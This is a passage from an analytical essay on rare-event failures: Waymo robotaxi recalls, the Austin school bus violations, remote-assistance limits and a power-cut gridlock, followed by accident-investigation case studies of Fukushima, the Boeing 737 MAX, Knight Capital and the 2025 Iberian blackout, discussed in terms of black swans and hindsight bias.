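| **February 2024** | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck under tow |
| **June 2024** | 672 | Drove into a telephone pole |
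| **May 2025** | 1,212 | Drove into gates, chains and similar barriers |
| **December 2025** | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses |

The pickup was an unusual sight because the tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle across two lanes. One Waymo hit it, and a few minutes later a second Waymo with the same software hit it too. The other recalls involved ordinary objects.

### The school buses of Austin

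American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus as children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, was recording similar violations on its bus cameras. By 20 November, it had counted 19 since the school year began in August, or about three every two weeks. In one case, a child who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road.

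Waymo updated its software and told the district, but the district wrote that at least five of the violations happened after that, in November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when pupils were arriving and leaving, and Waymo declined. In December, Waymo issued the recall. More violations followed, and by late January the district's total had passed 20. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, then opened its own investigation.

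The district had also let Waymo collect data from its buses to train the software, but *Wired* reported in March 2026 that this had not worked. Koopman cites the attempt to support his warning about retraining.

One violation in January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

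School buses stop many times every school day, the district had video of the violations, and the traffic rule is clear, so a shortage of data does not explain these failures. The difficulty was in fixing the problem and confirming that the fix had worked. At a rate of three violations every two weeks, two school weeks without a violation would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate had fallen at all. Engineers would have needed about 20 school weeks without a violation to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%.

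The right response also depends on details that are easy to confuse. Koopman notes that a stop sign on the side of a bus applies only while it is extended, and that a crossing guard's sign does not apply when the guard holds it loosely at their side. He adds that a child may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt or backpack.

An official from the district's police argued that people learn from their mistakes and Waymo's software apparently does not, since 98% of human drivers who receive one citation never receive another. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a fleet meets far more stopped buses than a person does. Suppose that both illegally pass one stopped bus in 5,000. A person who meets 100 stopped buses a year has about a 2% chance of another violation within the next year, while a fleet that meets 5,000 a month will average one violation a month. A fair comparison would require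 counting the buses that Waymo's cars did stop for. But the official was right that a repair should affect the whole fleet, since a company can change every car at once.

### Emergency scenes and the meaning of "edge case"

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers about what the agency called a clear pattern of interference with police officers and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The letter named no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests the details point to Waymo.

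Crash rates don't count a car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes without touching anything, although the delay could kill a patient. ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers* says that *TechCrunch* found at least six cases in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo and move it, including one during the response to a mass shooting. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's published data incomplete.

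"Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" Morrison wrote in the NHTSA letter, and he called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that cars can pose even when nothing has broken, uses the same term for a weakness in the design.

Koopman would agree that rarity doesn't excuse a driverless car's mistakes, but he defines edge cases by gaps in the training data rather than by rarity. By that definition, almost any mistake by a car with no broken parts involves an edge case. He describes two ways a situation can fall outside the data. A damp road lies between the dry and wet roads that a system has learned from, and the system might treat it as either. A flood is far outside both groups, so the system has no basis for a response.

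Driverless cars have had trouble with both sorts of situation. Some have driven onto flooded roads. In 2023, a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, drove into a construction site in San Francisco and got stuck in wet concrete. Road works are common, but every site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers. Koopman adds local habits that a visitor might not know, such as putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces in Pittsburgh.

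The two definitions suggest different remedies. If a situation is rare in the world, engineers may have to simulate it or make the car safe even when it doesn't recognize the situation. If it is common but missing from the data, they could have found it by looking, so they have less excuse for waiting until a car fails. Morrison in effect put emergency scenes in the second group.

He gave the companies until the end of July to explain how they would fix the problem, and NHTSA said it would also schedule meetings with them. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) notes that human drivers who obstruct emergency workers can face fines or jail, but that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the letter as part of a wider increase in scrutiny.

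The agency has continued to make driverless cars easier to deploy. On 31 July, it asked for comments on how companies can get exemptions for commercial deployment, in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026). It later extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of a carmakers' association (NHTSA, 2026). It says it is also working on safety standards for driverless cars. In late October, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas.

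### Remote assistance

Koopman expects driverless cars to need remote assistants for at least a decade. He says that by hiring them, the industry has in effect admitted that it has not solved the long tail of rare situations. In his view, a current robotaxi is a hybrid in which a computer does most of the driving and a person supplies common sense when the computer cannot interpret a situation. He does not object to this if companies do it safely, which he thinks depends on four conditions.

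1. The car has to know when to ask for help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and Koopman considers this problem far from solved.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, possibly including what happened before the request. A live picture of someone on the ground may not reveal whether they tripped or the car hit them.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and a company may not allow its staff to move a car remotely.
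4. The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare enough, because the car often can't catch them. If it asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it may drive through.

The Austin school bus violations involved failures of the first and fourth conditions. In most of them, the car apparently drove past the bus without requesting guidance, but in the January case it requested guidance and received the wrong answer.

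Even a small rate of failure to ask for help matters at Waymo's scale. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar situation once every 1,000 miles and asks for help 99% of the time. A fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week would then face 39 unfamiliar situations a week without asking for help.

Koopman says every driverless-car incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. That is nearly true by definition, because a person with enough warning, understanding and control could prevent almost any mistake. His list is useful for sorting incidents, but it does not show that better remote assistance would have been fast enough to prevent them. For example, a remote assistant cannot react in time when a child runs into the road half a second before impact.

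Waymo says the assistants give its software extra information in difficult or uncommon situations and have been part of the design from the start. It also says an outside auditor found its programme in line with the industry's best practices. The crash record reflects the software and the assistants working together, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without the assistants, or with fewer of them for each car.

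### Why both sides can be right

Waymo argues that its cars already meet many of the situations that challenge human drivers, and that their crash rate would not be so much lower if they could not handle them. It also expects to find failures faster with the Waymo Critic, a program it built to look for bad driving in simulations and in the millions of miles its cars drive each week, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. This automates the step of the loop where someone has to notice the failure. Waymo also cites a RAND study, separate from the mileage calculation, which found that deploying cars slightly better than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

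This argument and Koopman's are mostly compatible, because an average crash rate depends mainly on common situations. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, nearly all from familiar causes such as speeding, distraction and misjudged turns. A driverless car that avoids most of these might have 0.7, including 0.1 from situations it doesn't understand. If those rare failures doubled, the total would rise to 0.8, still 80% below the human rate. A driverless car can therefore have an excellent crash rate and still handle rare situations badly, especially if many of its failures block a street or frighten a child without hurting anyone.

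They disagree more about what the good average justifies. Waymo sees it as a reason to expand, with a safety case to support each release. Koopman thinks that collecting data and fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough for a small fleet, but that a company running a large one needs to deal with likely failures before they happen. He points out that aviation would not have become so safe if engineers had only waited for planes to crash.

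A larger fleet encounters rare hazards more often. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a hazard that occurs once in ten million miles about once in 830 years. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would encounter it about every two and a half weeks, and a fleet ten times as large would encounter it nearly four times a week. If the larger fleet's software failed half as often per mile, there would still be five times as many failures. Waymo is right that crash rates measure its driving better than the number of crashes does, but the number of blocked fire engines still matters to a fire department.

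### Many cars failing at once

Many cars in a large fleet can also fail at once. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco. Cruise said that crowds at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network, which interfered with its connection to the cars.

A larger failure followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But some cars first sent requests for confirmation to remote assistants. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and cars stood still at junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

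A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which keeps about eight assistants busy. During a power cut, each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 20 requests a minute, so about 120 cars can be moving at any moment. Another 20 are getting help, and about 860 are waiting.

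The power cut is a common-cause failure because it both creates the difficult situations and overwhelms the people who are supposed to help with them, though nothing is wrong with any single car or assistant. Test miles would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because a small fleet sends too few requests for help at once to form a queue, however many years it drives. Koopman therefore wants companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they experience one.

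After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but a person will no longer check some of the uncertain cases.

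## What accident investigations show about foreseen and unforeseen events

Cities lose power regularly, yet the line of stopped cars in San Francisco apparently surprised Waymo. Whether an event is foreseeable depends on who should have foreseen it, and in how much detail. Investigators of major accidents have the time, and often the legal powers, to find out what people knew beforehand, so their reports are a good place to look for real black swans.

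### Kinds of surprise

Like Taleb, the Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven thinks that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes three types:

- Nobody knew that the event could happen. This is an "unknown unknown", a phrase that engineers already used in the 1950s, according to Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016).
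- The people who assessed the risk did not know, but somebody else did. Aven calls this an "unknown known".
- People knew that the event was possible but judged it too improbable to matter.

Assessors can uncover an unknown known by asking more people, and they can recheck the reasoning behind a probability they dismissed. But they can only limit the harm from an unknown unknown.

*On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (Paté-Cornell, 2012) contrasts black swans, which come from gaps in knowledge, with "perfect storms", in which known factors happen to coincide. Engineers can try to calculate how often these known factors will coincide, as they do in a fault tree. Paté-Cornell complains that people in industry and government use both terms as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk.

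### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan off from the grid. Its emergency generators started, but within an hour a tsunami disabled nearly all of them, and three reactors overheated and melted down. The plant's design allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 m. The waves were over 14 m high, according to International Atomic Energy Agency figures reported by TheJournal.ie.

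There had been no sign of this during ordinary operation. The oldest reactor had run for 40 years, but if a tsunami of this size comes once in 1,000 years, a plant has a 96% chance of going 40 years without one.

The warning came from a 2008 calculation by the plant's owner, TEPCO, which estimated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 m. The company decided that it needed further studies, according to a press report reposted by ICSF. Greenpeace's *Lessons from Fukushima* says that officials called the estimate "unrealistic" and that TEPCO told the regulator, NISA, about the danger only four days before the earthquake. The main official account, the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, as quoted by International Business Times, found that TEPCO took no interim measures and that NISA did not require it to act promptly. In Aven's terms, TEPCO dismissed the probability, and its 2008 estimate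 was an unknown known for NISA.

Most of the backup generators and switchboards at Fukushima Daiichi stood low in the buildings, so one flood disabled them together. One air-cooled generator higher up survived, and operators used it to keep two of the reactors cool. An IAEA mission in 2011 concluded that the plant had too little defence in depth against tsunamis. At Onagawa, a nuclear plant closer to the epicentre, the wave was about 13 m high, but the owner had built the plant nearly 15 m above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

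In 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, NISA, with a more independent one that made operators reassess their tsunami risk and protect their backup power. Nuclear plants in several countries also bought portable pumps and generators, which help regardless of what caused the power loss.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The single-failure rule did not prevent this, because Boeing assumed pilots would recognize and correct a malfunction within seconds, and did not classify such a malfunction as catastrophic. The US House Transportation Committee's final report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals,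 which made it an unknown known for most crews.

Airlines had flown the MAX for 17 months without a fatal accident. On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew regained control, but their written report left out much of what had happened. The aircraft flew again the next morning and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

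On 7 November, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive on how crews should respond. An FAA analysis completed on 3 December estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, FlightGlobal reports. The analysts expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

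The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, expected within about seven months (ProgramBusiness, *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*). On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The estimate of 15 crashes implied a small short-term risk because fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying. Assuming each of the 4,800 aircraft would fly for 30 years, the chance of another crash during the seven months was about 2%. But this figure also assumes that 99% of crews would react in time. If one crew in ten failed to do so, the chance would be about 22%, and if half failed, about 70%. By December 2018, two crews had met the fault and one of them had crashed. Neither had read the directive, so later crews should have done better, but there was no evidence from actual flights that 99% of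 them would succeed.

The second crash was not a black swan for the FAA, which had identified the hazard and estimated the risk. Engineers were already repairing the fault, but the fleet remained at risk in the meantime. In PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, declines to call the agency's decision a mistake but admits that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve".

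Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high. It also limited the software's force so that pilots can always overcome it. The FAA required new simulator training.

### Knight Capital, 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that Knight's new software worked but one server still had old code. This failure is less obvious than the one in the version of the story told under Wentworth's essay, in which someone deployed faulty software to the live market.

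1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in the program that sent its orders to the market, but left the code in place.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on the program's servers but missed one of the eight. No second technician checked. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg.
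4. On 1 August, customers' orders set the switch. On the eighth server, this activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders.

Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost over $460 million, according to *SEC Charges Hedge Fund With Violations of Market Access Rule*. In their first attempt at a repair, the staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. The firm needed a rescue from investors within days, and a competitor bought it the following year, but it did not close, although the forum version implies that it did.

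Ordinary operation had not revealed the fault, because nobody had used the broken function for seven years. Staff received a direct warning on the morning of the accident, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had a better opportunity to learn from an earlier incident. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after an employee left test data in a live trading system. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system. In the terms of the repair models, Knight could have fixed a class of hazards but fixed only one.

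An automatic limit on the firm's exposure would have worked against this whole class of failures, even if no one had known about Power Peg. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that would stop trading. The exact sequence of errors may well have been an unknown unknown, but the SEC already had a rule requiring brokers to guard against erroneous orders.

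Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under that rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC later adopted stricter requirements for how exchanges and some other trading systems test and change their software. It had proposed these requirements before the Knight order, but a law firm's analysis on Mondaq noted that several of the order's findings about Knight resembled them.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

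At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity. Bialek (2026) calls it Europe's largest blackout since Italy's in 2003 and says it affected 55 million people. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarizes the findings of a panel of 49 experts.

The panel traced the collapse to high voltage. Long transmission lines push voltage up when they carry little power, as they often do on sunny days when solar panels supply nearby homes. Grid operators hold the voltage down by using generators or devices called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. A generator that disconnects to protect itself from high voltage stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and other generators disconnect. The times below come from the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's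 *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **12:03 to 12:22** | Power and voltage oscillate twice. Operators calm the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| **12:32:00** | Voltage starts to climb as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
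| **12:32:57** | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| **12:33:16** | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| **12:33:17** | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| **12:33:19** | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| **12:33:21** | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Several safeguards were missing or weak. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. Operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV at times, although the usual European limit was 420 kV and some generators could disconnect at 435 kV. Emergency systems automatically cut off customers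 as intended, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind because no earlier one in continental Europe had involved generators disconnecting in a cascade as the voltage rose. Only the sequence as a whole was new, however. Slides by EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, cite a 2023 presentation in which Spain's grid operator had already counted the hours of high voltage and the power plants that high voltage had disconnected. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, the operator had also identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. UKERC concludes that the conditions "should not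 have been unexpected or unmanageable".

Three weeks later, high voltage also blacked out North Macedonia. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the country's operator had run the grid above the 420 kV limit, and that every transformer connecting the main network to the lower-voltage one had disconnected.

The official scale for grid incidents did not help operators notice the danger. It counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, and Spain's voltage exceeded the threshold for 16 seconds during the collapse. None of the oscillations before the blackout qualified as incidents either, according to the chapter of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). A search of past incident reports for warnings would therefore have missed much of the relevant evidence.

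The press summed up the panel's findings as a "perfect storm of multiple factors", in the words of Maturana and Blackburn (2026). The label only partly fits Paté-Cornell's sense of the term, because the coincidence was much less unlikely than a list of separate causes suggests. Suppose a blackout needs six independent conditions, each present on one day in ten. All six would coincide about once in 2,700 years. If four of them were always present, all six would coincide about once every 100 days. In Spain, the rules for renewable plants, the manual reactors and the narrow voltage margin were permanent. Some of the other factors were linked, since calming the oscillations raised the voltage.

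Spain changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage. *The (Hopefully) Enlightening Blackout in Spain* (Batlle, Barruso and colleagues, 2025) describes how the government fast-tracked regulation it had long delayed, but parliament rejected a separate proposal to strengthen the grid. The panel's voluntary recommendations were automatic control of shunt reactors, a lower voltage limit in Spain and emergency plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

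### Hindsight and forgotten warnings

Case reports are most useful for explaining mechanisms. The report on Spain's blackout showed that a standard remedy for oscillations could raise the voltage to a dangerous level, which a statistical estimate of how often Spain has blackouts would not reveal. Operators elsewhere can now check whether their own remedies have the same side effect.

Accident reports are less reliable on whether people should have foreseen an accident. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about little-known historical events and estimate the chances of several outcomes. People who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

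Accident summaries can introduce the same error. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* says customers' orders triggered a "known coding defect". But Knight had never retested Power Peg after moving its counter, so its staff probably did not know about the defect until the accident.

Documents written before an accident are better evidence, because hindsight did not create them. Examples are TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7 m tsunami, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes and the Spanish counts of high voltage. But hindsight can still make these documents seem more prominent than they were among everything else managers had to read.

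Accident investigations don't show how many similar warnings came to nothing. Suppose an industry has 1,000 unresolved warnings, and five of them are each followed by a disaster. Investigators will find an ignored warning in every disaster, but a manager who acted on one of the 1,000 would have a one-in-200 chance of preventing a disaster. Whether acting is worthwhile then depends on its cost. If each disaster costs $100 billion, that chance is worth $500 million, so it would make sense to spend $10 million on watertight doors but not $1 billion on a sea wall.

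TEPCO spent three years on further studies. If the tsunami was a once-in-1,000-years event, there was a 99.7% chance that none would strike in that time, so the disaster is weak evidence that the delay was reckless. But if 100 operators each leave such a hazard unaddressed for three years, there is about a 26% chance of at least one disaster. A regulator has to judge the general practice of waiting, and can reasonably demand cheap precautions while the studies continue.

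It is also hard to establish what diligence would have achieved. Judges with access to the same documents disagreed about whether the Fukushima tsunami could have been foreseen and whether the disaster could have been prevented. In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court found the state not liable, reasoning that a sea wall based on the earlier estimates would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami of 2011. A month later, a Tokyo court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay about 13 trillion yen in damages, partly because making important rooms watertight could have prevented the disaster. A higher court overturned that order in 2025, finding that the executives could not have been expected to foresee the tsunami.

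The other cases allow firmer conclusions about particular measures. Grounding the MAX after the first crash would have prevented the second. The Iberian panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but more inertia, the stabilizing effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have. Many commentators had blamed a lack of inertia, so an operator who followed their advice could have spent a lot of money without preventing the blackout.

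People with a stake in the outcome also tend to emphasize different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, stressed that some power stations had failed to provide the voltage control that regulations required. Renewable energy associations, in a statement carried by Strategic Energy, replied that their plants had not been legally allowed to provide it. Both statements can be true because they concern different plants. The panel's report does not assign liability.

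The four cases count against the claim that disasters are unforeseeable. In each, someone had recognized the general kind of danger, and in three someone had measured or estimated it. Knight comes closest to an exception, but only if the accident is described by its exact sequence of errors. These are famous disasters with unusually thorough investigations, however, so they can't show what share of all disasters were foreseen.

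Accident investigations give limited support to the claim that diligence would have prevented the disasters. The precautions that look best, such as generators out of reach of water, a second sensor or an automatic trading limit, did not require an accurate forecast. Someone who worked hard to predict the specific tsunami or coding error could still have failed.

Researchers could test both claims better by tracking warnings from the day they were written, including those not followed by an accident. The Iberian panel recommended a step in this direction when it asked grid operators to investigate every unexpected generator disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong.
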